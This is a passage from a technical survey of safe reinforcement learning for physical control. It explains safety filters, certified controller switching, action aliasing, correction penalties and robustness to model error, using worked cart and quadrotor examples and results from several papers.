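| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| CBF filter | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| MPS | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

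PS2-RL with a learned backup policy had the lowest error of the methods that were always safe. Some error is unavoidable because the references leave the permitted region. A unicycle that followed the reference wherever allowed and otherwise stayed at the limit would have an error of 0.35 m, and a quadrotor that did the same would have an error of 0.19 m.

The comparison with the other filters is harder to interpret. The quadrotor's filter was a high-order CBF that could change only the thrust, although the drone also needs to rotate to avoid the ceiling. Its large error therefore reflects this barrier more than CBFs in general. The task policy for MPS trained without the shield, so the MPS results combine the effects of the shield and the training. An exact one-step check should also rule out the violations that MPS had in the unicycle task. The paper suggests that chattering caused them,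 which would mean that the implementation departed from the theory.

### What the learned backup policy adds

The difference between the last two rows comes from the backup policy alone. In the paper's quadrotor simulations, both backup policies started from thousands of states close to those the task requires. The hand-designed policy recovered from 60% of them and the learned one from 84%. For states within 25 cm of the ceiling, the learned policy raised the recovery rate from 35.5% to 69.3%.

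These percentages are not shares of the maximal safe set, which takes too much computation to find for ten state variables. For the unicycle, the paper does compare the learned set with the maximal one, using a Hamilton–Jacobi solution at a speed of 5 m/s. This comparison used a separate backup policy, trained with a horizon of three seconds instead of one. The learned set contained 98.2% of the grid points that were safe in the Hamilton–Jacobi solution.

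The projection has to remain active after training. With the projection removed after training, the paper's best quadrotor policy crossed the ceiling in every episode, by 0.49 m on average, because the network had learned to rely on the projection to avoid it. Adding the projection to a policy trained without it restored safety, but the position error was about 0.91 m, compared with 0.50 m for the policy trained with it.

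On one graphics card, the quadrotor's backup policy took 40 minutes to train and its task policy took nearly 13 hours. Each decision took 0.62 ms, well within the 20 ms between decisions. Adding two walls raised the number of inequalities in the projection from 110 to 312 but increased the decision time by only 32%, and all episodes were still safe.

The guarantee requires known, deterministic dynamics. The filter relies on simulating the backup policy, so a recovery that succeeds in simulation could fail in practice because of an unmodelled gust or a weak motor. The paper leaves uncertain dynamics, limits based on camera or other sensor data, and hardware tests to future work.

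### Choosing among certified controllers

A filter corrects actions after the agent has proposed them. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, April 2026) instead restricts what the agent can propose. The paper concerns a simulated 1.5 kg quadrotor that flies to a point and hovers there. The agent chooses among feedback controllers rather than commanding the motors itself. The controllers have different gains, which determine how strongly the drone reacts to errors in position, velocity and heading. If every controller keeps the drone in the same safe set, the agent can explore freely.

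The agent used a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each choice. Tsai and colleagues compared following its preferred choices with replacing some or all of them with random ones. All results except the highest pitch are averages over 40 ten-second flights.

| Policy | Total reward | Changes of gains | Average peak pitch | Highest pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | −1,873 | 27 | 9.7° | 18.0° |
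| 10% random | −1,914 | 206 | 9.9° | 18.0° |
| 30% random | −2,143 | 515 | 9.8° | 18.3° |
| Fully random | −2,353 | 987 | 10.0° | 18.8° |

No flight broke a limit. Learning improved the reward and greatly reduced the number of changes, but even random choices barely affected the pitch. Tsai and colleagues conclude that safety comes from the set of controllers and performance from the policy.

### Is switching between safe controllers safe?

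The simulation supports that conclusion, but the April proof doesn't establish it. The proof gives each controller its own Lyapunov function,

V(z) = zᵀP(k)z,

where z is the tracking error and the matrix P(k) depends on the gains k. Each controller therefore keeps the drone in its own ellipsoid. A state inside the ellipsoid of one controller can be outside that of another, so a switch can start the next controller beyond the region for which it has a guarantee.

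Two controllers for the cart show how this can go wrong:

- stiff: u = −4x − 0.1v
- soft: u = −0.25x − 0.1v

Either controller alone returns a cart released at rest at x = 0.2 m to the centre, and the cart never goes more than 0.2 m from the centre. An agent could instead use the stiff controller whenever the cart moves towards the centre and the soft one whenever it moves away. The stiff controller then brings the cart to the centre at 0.38 m/s, and the soft one brakes so weakly that the cart travels 0.66 m past the centre. On its return, the cart passes the centre at about 1 m/s and hits the wall.

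The April paper also claims that the ball ‖z‖ < δ is forward-invariant if all the controllers are stable. The stiff controller is a counterexample even without switching, because the cart starts with ‖(x, v)‖ = 0.2 and reaches the centre with ‖(x, v)‖ = 0.38.

One solution is a minimum dwell time between switches, which lets each Lyapunov function fall enough to offset any increase at the next switch. In the cart example, suitably scaled Lyapunov functions decay at a rate of 0.1 per second, and a switch can multiply the value by four, so a dwell time of ln 4/0.1, or about 14 seconds, is sufficient. The April paper mentions a dwell time to avoid excessive switching, but the proof doesn't use it. The random policy changed gains 987 times in 1,000 simulation steps, so any dwell time in that test was at most one step.

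The other solution is a single Lyapunov function for all the controllers. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, provide one in a follow-up from September. They find a matrix P that satisfies

AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ ≤ −Q

for each of 81 controllers, where Aᵢ describes the error dynamics under controller i, Q is a positive definite matrix, and ≤ compares matrices. Every controller then pushes the error back into the same ellipsoid, provided that the ellipsoid is large enough to absorb the effect of the moving reference. The agent can switch at any time, in any order, without a dwell time. This closes the gap in the April proof for the new set of controllers.

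The follow-up also tests a second set with a wider range of gains. Each of the 81 controllers in this set is stable, but the same calculation finds no common Lyapunov function of this form, though another kind of certificate might exist. No certificate can exist for the cart's stiff and soft controllers, because switching between them makes the swings grow.

In normal simulated flights, both sets were safe every time. With a 60 ms sensing delay, which the proof doesn't cover, the certified set was still safe in all flights, while the uncertified set was safe in only 2%. But the uncertified set also contains more extreme gains, which may explain the difference better than the missing certificate does.

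The certificate applies only if the model is exact and the motors never reach their limits, and it covers only bounds on the tracking error. Learning also brought a modest benefit, reducing the average hover error from 13.3 mm with fixed gains from the middle of the range to 10.9 mm with the agent.

### What each approach needs and what it gives up

The cart allows a direct comparison of the safe sets. The percentages show how much of the maximal safe set each approach can use.

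| Approach | Needed in advance | Computed at each step | Share for the cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBF from the stopping distance | dynamics and a valid barrier function | small quadratic programme | 100% |
| CBF from a linear speed limit | dynamics and a valid barrier function | small quadratic programme | 53% |
| Backup set, full braking | dynamics and a certified base set | simulation of the backup policy, then a switch or projection | 100% |
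| Backup set, half braking | dynamics and a certified base set | simulation of the backup policy, then a switch or projection | 71% |
| Learned critic | a simulator in which failures do no harm | one additional network | nearly 100% where tested, but not guaranteed |
| Certified controllers | dynamics and a common Lyapunov function | choice of a controller | 24% with the LQR ellipsoid |

Choosing among certified controllers needs the least computation during operation, but it suits only tasks that those controllers can already perform. For example, an agent that chooses among hover gains cannot learn to fly a vertical loop. A backup set allows any manoeuvre from which the backup policy can recover, so it suits agile tasks better if the model is accurate. A learned critic is the practical choice when occasional failures are tolerable and nobody can write down a usable model, as for a humanoid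 in contact with its surroundings.

The cart example overstates how well backup sets usually work, because the cart's best backup policy is obvious. A quadrotor flying upside down just below a ceiling has no obvious best backup policy. The learned policy failed to recover from 31% of the test states near the ceiling, and it is unknown how many of those states any controller could have recovered from.

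## What happens to learning when a safety filter overrides the agent?

A filter that overrides an action also changes the data the agent learns from. In the earlier cart example, the predictive filter replaces full acceleration with half-strength braking at x = 0.22 m and 1.2 m/s. The agent then receives the reward for braking although it proposed accelerating, and the learning algorithm has to credit that reward to either the proposed action or the executed one.

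### Two places for the filter

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to do this in actor-critic algorithms, where one network (the actor) proposes an action u and another (the critic) estimates the return Q that will follow. Let φ(u) be the action that the filter executes.

- With the filter in the environment, the critic estimates the return after the agent proposes u. The algorithm treats the filter as part of the unknown dynamics, so any standard method runs unchanged. The actor moves u in the direction in which Q(s, u) rises.
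- With the filter in the policy, φ is the last layer of the actor, as in PS2-RL. The critic estimates the return after the system executes φ(u), and the actor's gradient passes through the filter by the chain rule: dQ/du = Q′(φ(u)) · φ′(u). This requires a differentiable filter and more computation.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both cases, but the agent can learn differently in each as it approaches that return.

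### Action aliasing

In the example above, the filter allows inputs up to −0.5, so it turns every proposal between −0.5 and +1, three quarters of the motor's range, into −0.5. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. Suppose the cart's target lies some way before the wall, so that the best input is −0.8, and that executing an input u has the value −(u + 0.8)².

| Proposed input | Executed input | Value without the filter | Value with the filter |
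|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −0.5 | −3.24 | −0.09 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.64 | −0.09 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

When an actor proposes 0 without the filter, the value has a slope of −1.6, which would move the actor towards harder braking. With the filter in the environment, an accurate critic is flat from −0.5 to +1, so the slope at 0 is zero. With the filter in the policy, the critic has a slope of −0.6 at the executed input, but a small change in the proposal doesn't change that input. φ′ is therefore zero, and so is its product with the critic's slope. In both cases the actor keeps proposing 0, although braking harder would be better.

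When the agent controls several inputs, a filter that picks the closest safe action removes only the part of the gradient that is perpendicular to the active limit. For example, a drone that may not apply more thrust can still learn how to tilt. Where two limits meet at a corner, many proposed actions map to the same point, and the gradient can vanish in both directions.

Algorithms with random policies, such as PPO and advantage actor-critic (A2C), raise the probability of proposals that turned out better than expected, without differentiating the filter. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements produce identical updates if the critic rates only states, as in A2C. Aliasing still limits what these algorithms can learn, because all proposals in the aliased range have the same outcome. If the proposals are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, about 5%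 of them fall below −0.5, where the agent can learn that harder braking leads to a better outcome. With a standard deviation of 0.1, only about three in ten million do.

### Correction penalties

The usual remedy with the filter in the environment is to deduct a correction penalty from the reward,

w‖u − φ(u)‖²,

where w is a weight. At the proposal u = 0, the penalty adds a slope of −w, which moves the actor towards −0.5, where the filter stops intervening.

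In principle, penalising the agent for corrections does not reduce performance. An agent that expects a correction can propose the corrected action instead, which earns the same reward without the penalty. The best executed behaviour is therefore unchanged, provided that the filter does not change safe actions. However, an agent that explores at random still incurs penalties. If its proposals for one input are centred on the limit with a standard deviation of σ, half of them need correcting and the average penalty is wσ²/2 per step. A large penalty weight w therefore teaches the agent to stay away from the limit even when the best action lies on it.

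When the filter is treated as part of the policy, the actor's gradient can vanish inside the filter, and a penalty in the reward cannot restore it. Designers instead add the squared correction directly to the actor's loss. This term depends only on the present correction, and it can move a proposed action to the edge of the set of safe actions but no further inside. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates the sum of all future penalties from the proposed action. Its gradient bypasses the filter. For the cart, this critic can capture the benefit of braking harder now to avoid corrections later.

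### Results on four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues tested these designs on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a planar quadrotor, steering a point robot around obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They trained each design seven times. The table gives the average return with TD3, an algorithm that learns deterministic policies. Values closer to zero are better. For each remedy, the table shows the result with the best of four weights.

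| Design | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Navigation | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter in the environment | −11.5 | −49.4 | −34.2 | −16.1 |
| … with a correction penalty | −13.2 | −42.8 | −32.7 | −18.7 |
| Filter in the policy | −10.5 | −66.3 | −51.3 | −26.5 |
| … with an extra loss | −8.1 | −49.3 | −26.1 | −13.6 |
| … with a penalty critic | −7.5 | −44.3 | −31.0 | −12.6 |

Without remedies, putting the filter in the policy gave clearly worse results on three tasks, and several runs failed to converge. Markgraf and colleagues attribute this to the gradient being exactly zero. A filter in the environment leaves only the true value flat, and an imperfect critic usually keeps some slope by accident. With a suitable remedy, a filter in the policy performed at least as well on every task as a penalised filter in the environment, but training took 3 to 12 times as long.

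The best remedy depended on whether the actions that perform best are also safe. In the balancing tasks, the best action is usually well inside the safe range, and the penalty critic did best. In the navigation task, an obstacle always blocks the direct route, so the best safe action is usually at the edge of that range, and the simpler extra loss was enough.

The penalty weight w also affected the return. For the pendulum with the filter in the environment, raising w from 0.1 to 2 lowered the return from −13.2 to −45.5. On the navigation task, the same change lowered it from −34.2 to −48.1 and raised the number of interventions per episode from 86 to 97. The penalty depends on the size of the corrections rather than their number, so a larger weight doesn't necessarily make them rarer.

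Without remedies, the two arrangements gave the same results for A2C, as the theory predicts. The correction penalty raised A2C's pendulum return from −177 to −25 at the best weight, but it slightly reduced the return on the navigation task.

### Runs that never start learning

Aliasing can also stop learning completely when the filter is part of the environment. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) trained agents through a filter that uses a Koopman model, which approximates nonlinear dynamics by a linear model with more variables. On two cart-pole tasks, 4 of 10 runs with soft actor-critic never learned. Their final returns were between 8 and 32, compared with about 136 for the others.

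In one stalled run, the filter mapped 55% of the action range to a single action. The critic's estimate varied by less than 0.001 over the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a healthy run, so it was nearly constant even for actions the filter left unchanged. Kushwaha and Biron explain that if this aliasing covers much of the range early in training, the critic can learn to ignore the action.

They then added a correction penalty with a weight of 0.3. All four stalled runs recovered, with returns between 134 and 137, and the healthy runs were unaffected. Ten runs are a small sample, but the recovery of the same four runs and the critic measurements both support the explanation. They chose the weight on this task, so it may not be the best elsewhere. A weight of 1 was already too large for one run, which recovered only partially.

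The penalty worked best with a critic trained on proposed actions. When Kushwaha and Biron trained the critic on executed actions instead, one run in ten stalled despite the penalty. The actor then searches for the proposal with the critic's highest estimate, but the critic has no data on proposals that the filter overrides. Training was also about six times slower because the filter had to run for every action used in a training target.

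### Does a perfect filter cost performance?

These failures concern the process of learning. Whether filtering also limits the final result is a separate matter, and Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not. They call a filter perfect, or least restrictive, if it meets two conditions at every state in the maximal safe set:

- Whatever the agent proposes, the executed action keeps the system in the set.
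- If the proposed action already does so, the filter leaves it unchanged.

The theorem treats the filter as part of the environment. It assumes that every episode starts in the maximal safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the dynamics, rewards and filter do not change over time. Under these assumptions, the system never leaves the safe set during training, however bad the policy is. If a policy's return in the filtered environment is within ε of the best possible, then running it with the same filter gives a return within ε of that of the best policy that is always safe.

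The core of the proof is a comparison of two maximisations. In the filtered environment, the best value satisfies

V(s) = max over all u of [r(s, φ(u)) + γ E V(s′)],

where s′ is the state that follows φ(u). For an agent that may choose only safe actions, the equation is

V(s) = max over safe u of [r(s, u) + γ E V(s′)].

The filter φ never produces an unsafe action and leaves every safe action unchanged, so as u ranges over all actions, φ(u) ranges over exactly the safe ones. The two right-hand sides are therefore equal for any V. Because γ is below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the best values are the same.

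The proof doesn't require the filter to choose the closest safe action. A filter that replaces every unsafe proposal with full braking would also work, because the agent can always propose a gentler safe action itself. Aliasing doesn't affect the result either, since it makes some proposals equivalent without removing any safe action.

### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the approach on two Safety Gymnasium tasks in which a simulated car had to reach a goal without touching walls or pillars, or drive quickly around a circle without touching the walls. They used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy and a safety value, and built two filters from them. The value-based filter overrides an action when the learned safety value is too low. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and accepts the action if the car can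 stop within 100 steps.

Over five training runs per task, the rollout-based filter allowed no violations. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either CPO or unfiltered soft actor-critic, whose episodes ended at the first violation. On the goal task, both filtered agents matched the unfiltered agent's return, and CPO needed far more training to reach it. On the circle task, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and had the highest return.

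The theorem guarantees only that filtering does not lower the best safe return, so it cannot explain that last result. The other methods must have ended up with policies below their own optimum. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter helped by removing unproductive exploration, since driving faster around the circle brings the car into the walls more often. The experiments also used learned, imperfect filters, so they show that the approach can work without the theorem's exact conditions but don't test the theorem itself.

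### Filters that cover only part of the safe set

Few real filters cover the whole maximal safe set. The same proof works for a smaller safe set if the filter allows every action that keeps the system inside that set. The agent then learns the best policy among those that keep the system there. The loss in performance depends on the task.

Suppose the cart must travel from rest at the left wall to within 1 cm of the right wall as fast as possible without hitting it. The table gives the shortest time for each safe set from the earlier sections.

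| Safe set | Share of the maximal safe set | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal safe set | 100% | 2.7 s |
| Half-strength braking | 71% | 3.3 s |
| Linear speed limit, v ≤ 0.71(1 − x) | 53% | 8.1 s |
| LQR ellipsoid | 24% | impossible |

Half-strength braking makes the trip take about 20% longer, and the linear speed limit makes it take three times as long because the cart has to approach the wall slowly. The ellipsoid extends at most 0.71 m from the centre, so the agent cannot complete the task however long it trains. If the task were to balance at the centre of the track, the ellipsoid might not reduce performance at all.

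A filter can also be too restrictive even when it uses the right safe set. With a low decay rate, the cart's stopping-distance barrier function forces the cart to brake in states where it could still accelerate safely, so the filter fails the second condition of a perfect filter.

Training time is the other limitation. The theorem carries over the convergence guarantee of the designer's algorithm, along with its conditions, such as trying every relevant action often enough. Such guarantees exist for value tables. A neural actor-critic can stop exploring long before it finds the best policy, as happened in the stalled cart-pole runs. A perfect filter would not have prevented those stalls, because it also maps many proposed actions to the same one. Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning under a filter to future work.

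### Adding the filter only after training

The theorem applies to a policy that is optimal in the filtered environment, so it is consistent with the finding that PS2-RL's quadrotor tracked its path less accurately when the filter was added only after training. A policy trained without the filter is optimised for a different environment. For example, a drone might learn to reach its goal through a narrow gap. If a filter that blocks the gap is added later, the drone may hover in front of it indefinitely. Had the drone trained with the filter, it would have learned to fly around.

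Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, compared agents trained with and without a safety filter on a simulated Crazyflie drone. The drone had to follow a figure-eight in five seconds, but the position limits were 5% tighter than the path, so perfect tracking would violate them. The filtered agents trained with a predictive safety filter, a correction penalty and safe starting states. The others trained without a filter, some with a fixed penalty for each violation and some with no penalty. Each design had five training runs with PPO, and the highest possible return was 250.

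| Training | Return with the filter | Return without the filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

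Adding the filter to the unpenalised policy reduced its return from 222 to 200. The best agent trained with the filter reached 214. Most of this improvement was also available without filtered training, since a simple violation penalty raised the return to 210. With a standard deviation of about 14 in each result, the remaining difference of 4 is small. The clearer advantage was safety during training, where the filter reduced violations from more than two thirds of all steps to about one in 450. (It didn't eliminate them because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues softened the filter's constraints so that it could always find a solution.)

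Filtered training also reduced chattering. The measure of how quickly the inputs changed fell from 16.4 for the unpenalised policy to 7.5 with a correction weight of 1 and to 3.8 with a weight of 10.

They then tested the simulation-trained policies, without further training, on a real Crazyflie that flew a horizontal figure-eight twice in 15 seconds. Over five flights each, the best filtered agent had an average return of 316 out of 375, 20% higher than the 264 of the agent trained without a filter or penalty. The agent trained with a violation penalty reached 312. On the real drone, too, learning about the limits at all mattered more than learning about them from a filter.

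### Starting and resetting inside the safe set

A filter cannot keep an episode safe if it starts in a state from which no sequence of actions can prevent a constraint violation. If a designer drew the cart's starting states at random from |x| ≤ 1 m and |v| ≤ 2 m/s, a third of its episodes would start in such states, and the agent would learn little from those episodes about staying safe.

Bo, Yin and Liu (2023), in *Control invariant set enhanced reinforcement learning for process control*, avoid this by using a known control-invariant set throughout training. Bo, Agyeman and colleagues (2023), in *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning*, extend the method to systems with disturbances. The set enters the training in three ways:

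- Every episode starts at a random state in the set.
- The agent receives a reward r₁ if the next state is in the set and a lower reward r₂ if it is not. To include a task, r₁ can be a function such as the negative distance to a target, as long as it always exceeds r₂.
- If an action takes the system out of the set, the simulator returns the system to its previous state, and the agent tries again from there.

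Like a filter, the reset keeps the system in the set, but it doesn't replace the action. The agent receives the low reward for the action it proposed, so an unsafe action never looks as good as a safe one. Using a reset as a pause also always lowers the return. Every r₁ exceeds r₂, so staying in the set from a state s has a value V(s) greater than r₂/(1 − γ), which means that r₂ + γV(s) is less than V(s).

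A real system cannot jump back to its previous state, so the method needs a different procedure after deployment. A supervisor predicts the next state for each proposed action. If the predicted state is outside the set, the agent trains further on that state until it proposes a safe action or runs out of attempts. If it runs out, the supervisor takes a safe action from a table prepared in advance. When there are disturbances, the supervisor checks the worst one the model allows.

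Both papers report that sampling efficiency improved significantly on a simulated chemical reactor. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested safe starting states on the simulated Crazyflie. They didn't need to compute the set of safe states explicitly, because they drew random states and kept those from which the predictive filter could find a valid plan. Agents trained with both these starting states and filtered actions reached 80% of their final return ten times faster than agents trained the standard way, and needed 2.5 times fewer steps to exceed a return of 200.

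Training with the filter, safe starts and the correction penalty needed fewer steps, but each step took about five times as long, so exceeding a return of 200 took roughly twice as much computing time. In the more detailed simulator used for the hardware tests, a filtered step took only about 14% longer, so the reduction in steps would outweigh the extra time per step. The same applies to learning on a real robot, where each step takes real time and each crash can damage the hardware.

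### Should the agent learn to do without the filter?

An agent that always trains with a filter can come to depend on it. On the simulated Crazyflie, the agent trained with a correction penalty of weight 1 had the best return with the filter on, but its return fell from 214 to 31 when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues switched the filter off. With a weight of 10, switching it off did not change the average return. Every policy they tested still broke some limits without the filter, so they advise keeping it on even for agents trained with the penalty.

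Kushwaha and Biron obtained more independent policies on their quadrotor tasks. When they turned the filter off, an average of at most 2.1% of episodes on each task broke a limit that the filter had protected. With the same penalty weight, the share was 15% and 30% on the cart-pole tasks and at least 80% on two walking and running tasks.

Depending on the filter does the agent no harm if the filter is always available, which the theorem of Oh and colleagues assumes. Learning to act safely without it is useful when the filter is too slow for the onboard computer, or as a backup in case the filter fails. It also means fewer corrections during normal operation. However, it reduces performance. Raising the correction weight from 1 to 100 lowered the filtered return on the Crazyflie from 214 to 202.

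Advantage-based intervention, which Wagener, Boots and Cheng introduced in 2021, is designed for agents that will eventually operate without a filter. It needs a backup policy and an estimate of the risk of failure, C(s, u), if the agent takes action u now and the backup policy takes over afterwards. The mechanism intervenes when

C(s, u) − C(s, backup action) > η,

that is, when the proposed action is riskier than the backup action by more than a threshold η. The backup policy then controls the system for the rest of the episode. For the learner, the episode ends at that moment with a penalty.

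For the cart, with full braking as the backup policy and a small η, this mechanism blocks the same actions as a switching filter, but the agent learns something different from a blocked action. A filter in the environment gives the agent the reward for the replacement action, so relying on the filter can be as good as acting safely. Advantage-based intervention gives the agent a penalty and no further reward, so the best policy avoids interventions. All blocked actions still have the same value, but it is now lower than the value of the safe actions next to them.

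If the risk estimates are exact, each accepted action adds at most η to the risk of the backup policy, and the discounted total over an episode is at most η/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.0001, this bound is 0.01. After training, the designer can remove the mechanism. The policy behaves as before until it first proposes an action that the mechanism would have blocked, so removing the mechanism raises the probability of failure by at most the probability of such a proposal.

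The drawback of this approach is that the agent stops learning from an episode at the first intervention. An untrained agent may therefore see little of the later part of a task, as with early termination, whereas a filter corrects the action and lets the episode continue. The final policy also has only a probabilistic guarantee, so the approach suits systems that can tolerate a small risk of failure better than those that must never fail.

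## What becomes of the guarantee when the model is wrong?

A filter approves an action because a model predicts that the system can still stay safe afterwards. If the prediction is wrong, the filter may approve an unsafe action.

The predictive filter that stopped the cart exactly at the wall applied half-strength braking at x = 0.22 m and 1.2 m/s. This left only one valid plan, which was to brake fully from the next step on. Suppose the track slopes slightly towards the wall from here, reducing the cart's deceleration by 0.2 m/s². One step later, the cart is 1 mm farther along and 0.02 m/s faster than predicted. According to the model, full braking would now stop it at 1.02 m, past the wall, so the filter finds no valid plan. Even with full braking, the cart hits the wall at 0.56 m/s. The proof of recursive feasibility assumed that the system lands exactly where the plan predicted, so even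 this small error was enough to invalidate the guarantee.

### The braking boundary with a disturbance

A designer can allow for such losses in advance. If an unknown disturbance can push the cart in either direction with up to 0.2 m/s², the controller can count on only 0.8 m/s² of braking. A cart moving right is then safe under the same condition as the earlier cart with uncertain brakes:

x + v²/1.6 ≤ 1.

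The earlier proof still holds. Let q be the left-hand side and a the cart's actual acceleration. Then q changes at the rate v(1 + a/0.8). Under full braking, a is at most −0.8 whatever the disturbance, so q cannot rise.

| Strongest disturbance | Highest safe speed at x = 0.5 m | Share of the undisturbed safe set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 m/s | 100% |
| 0.2 m/s² | 0.89 m/s | 89% |
| 0.5 m/s² | 0.71 m/s | 71% |
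| 0.8 m/s² | 0.45 m/s | 45% |

A disturbance stronger than the motor leaves no safe state. The guarantee also depends on the disturbance bound being correct. If a cart on the new boundary at x = 0.5 m meets a disturbance of 0.3 m/s² instead of the assumed 0.2 m/s², it hits the wall at 0.32 m/s.

The same calculation covers model errors, because Schoellig and colleagues combine them with external disturbances in a single term. If the motor delivers up to 20% less acceleration than the model predicts, the error is at most 0.2|u|, which never exceeds 0.2 m/s². Using this maximum is cautious because it allows for the full error even while the cart coasts.

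### Robust invariance and constraint tightening

A set is robustly invariant under a policy if the policy keeps the system in the set for every disturbance within the bound. A predictive filter needs a terminal set with this property. It also has to allow for disturbances on the way there, because the real state may be anywhere in a region around each predicted state. Constraint tightening shrinks the limits on the predicted path by the size of this region, so that the real path satisfies the original limits.

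The region grows with time. A constant push of 0.2 m/s² moves the cart by 0.1t² metres in t seconds and changes its speed by 0.2t m/s.

| Time ahead | Largest position error | Largest speed error | Limit on the planned position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.025 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.975 m |
| 1 s | 0.1 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.9 m |
| 2 s | 0.4 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.6 m |
| 3 s | 0.9 m | 0.6 m/s | 0.1 m |

After 3.2 seconds the region is wider than the track, so no plan that long is valid, even for a cart at rest in the middle.

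The terminal condition fails sooner because the whole region must fit inside the terminal set. Standstill worked well as a terminal set for the undisturbed cart, but it contains no moving states, so it cannot hold a region with any spread in speed. The LQR ellipsoid can hold such a region, and it stays invariant under this disturbance. But the region outgrows it after about 1.7 seconds, even if the plan ends exactly at the ellipsoid's centre. A longer plan can therefore leave no usable states, although it always made more states usable when there were no disturbances.

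The usual remedy is to plan for the corrections that the controller will make later. Instead of fixed inputs, the plan then contains inputs of the form

planned input + K(real state − predicted state),

where K is a feedback gain. With the LQR gains, the cart's position error never exceeds about 0.20 m and its speed error 0.16 m/s, however long the plan. The corrections can require up to 0.27 m/s², so the plan itself may use only 0.73 m/s² of the motor's range.

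### Safe exploration with Gaussian processes

These calculations require a bound on the error, but the designer of a learning system rarely knows one. Early work on safe exploration estimated the bound from data with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process predicts a value and a variance for every state and input. Its kernel, a function chosen by the designer, specifies how closely the outcomes at two points are related. Suppose the variance is 1 everywhere before any data, and the learner takes one measurement with a noise variance of 0.01. The variance then falls to 1 − 0.81/1.01, or about 0.2, at a point whose kernel value with the measured point is 0.9, and stays at 1 at an unrelated point.

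In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues used such a model to enlarge a certified region of attraction, a set of states from which a controller returns the system to its equilibrium. They certified a region if a Lyapunov function decreased everywhere in it for all dynamics within the model's confidence bounds. The learner then collected data inside the region, which narrowed the bounds and allowed a larger region to be certified. In 2018, Koller and colleagues added a planner that predicted ellipsoids containing the future states with high probability, and accepted a plan only if the last ellipsoid lay in a terminal safe set. The system could therefore explore outside this set as long as it had a plan for returning to it.

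Berkenkamp and colleagues checked the Lyapunov condition on a grid of states, which becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. Koller and colleagues avoided a grid over the whole safe set, but their ellipsoids widened with every step of the plan. Both methods also used Gaussian processes, and fitting one typically takes time proportional to the cube of the number of data points, according to Schoellig and colleagues. Ten times as much data therefore takes 1,000 times as long to fit, and a drone that records 50 transitions a second collects 30,000 in ten minutes.

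The variance is also only as reliable as the kernel. Schoellig and colleagues illustrate this with a car that learns the height of wavy terrain from measurements with a gap in the middle. The Gaussian process gives wide error bounds in the gap when its settings are suitable, but otherwise its predictions can be wrong and overconfident. A filter that relies on such predictions would tighten its constraints too little.

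### A predictive filter with neural network dynamics

Neural networks can learn from far more data, but a single network gives no warning when it has to extrapolate. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* therefore uses an ensemble of networks, each of which predicts the next state and the variance of the noise. Where data are plentiful, the networks' predictions should be similar. For each state variable, the filter in effect compares two variances:

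certainty = noise variance / (noise variance + variance between the networks).

If the noise variance is 0.01 and the variance between the networks is 0.001, the certainty is 0.91. If both are 0.01, it is 0.5. The filter averages the certainty over the state variables and permits only plans that stay where the average exceeds a threshold, such as 0.9. This prevents it from choosing a plan that looks safe only because the model is wrong. However, the average can exceed the threshold even when the model is completely uncertain about one variable. For a drone with 12 state variables, the average is 0.92 when one variable has a certainty of zero and the other 11 have a certainty of 1.

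Within the permitted region, the filter predicts an ellipsoid of possible states for each step. The next ellipsoid has to contain the sum of

- the present ellipsoid, carried forward by the linearised dynamics and the feedback gain;
- the noise of one step;
- a bound on the error of the linearisation, which grows with the size of the ellipsoid.

Every ellipsoid must lie inside the constraint set, and the last one must lie inside the terminal set. A known safe controller provides the first terminal set and collects the first data. The terminal set then grows with experience, as described earlier.

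The proof that a valid plan always remains relies on seven assumptions. Where certainty is high, the networks must never underestimate the noise, and their average error must be negligible. More data must never make the model worse. The designer must know how fast the dynamics, the noise and the certainty can change. The terminal controller must keep whole ellipsoids, not just single states, in the terminal set. After each step, the newly predicted ellipsoids must fit inside the old ones. The assumption about the average error is the hardest to check during operation, since five networks that share a mistake give similar predictions.

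The paper tested the ellipsoids on a simulated cart-pole with a well-trained model and known values for the noise bound and the rates of change. In 100,000 simulated runs, the real states stayed inside the predicted ellipsoids.

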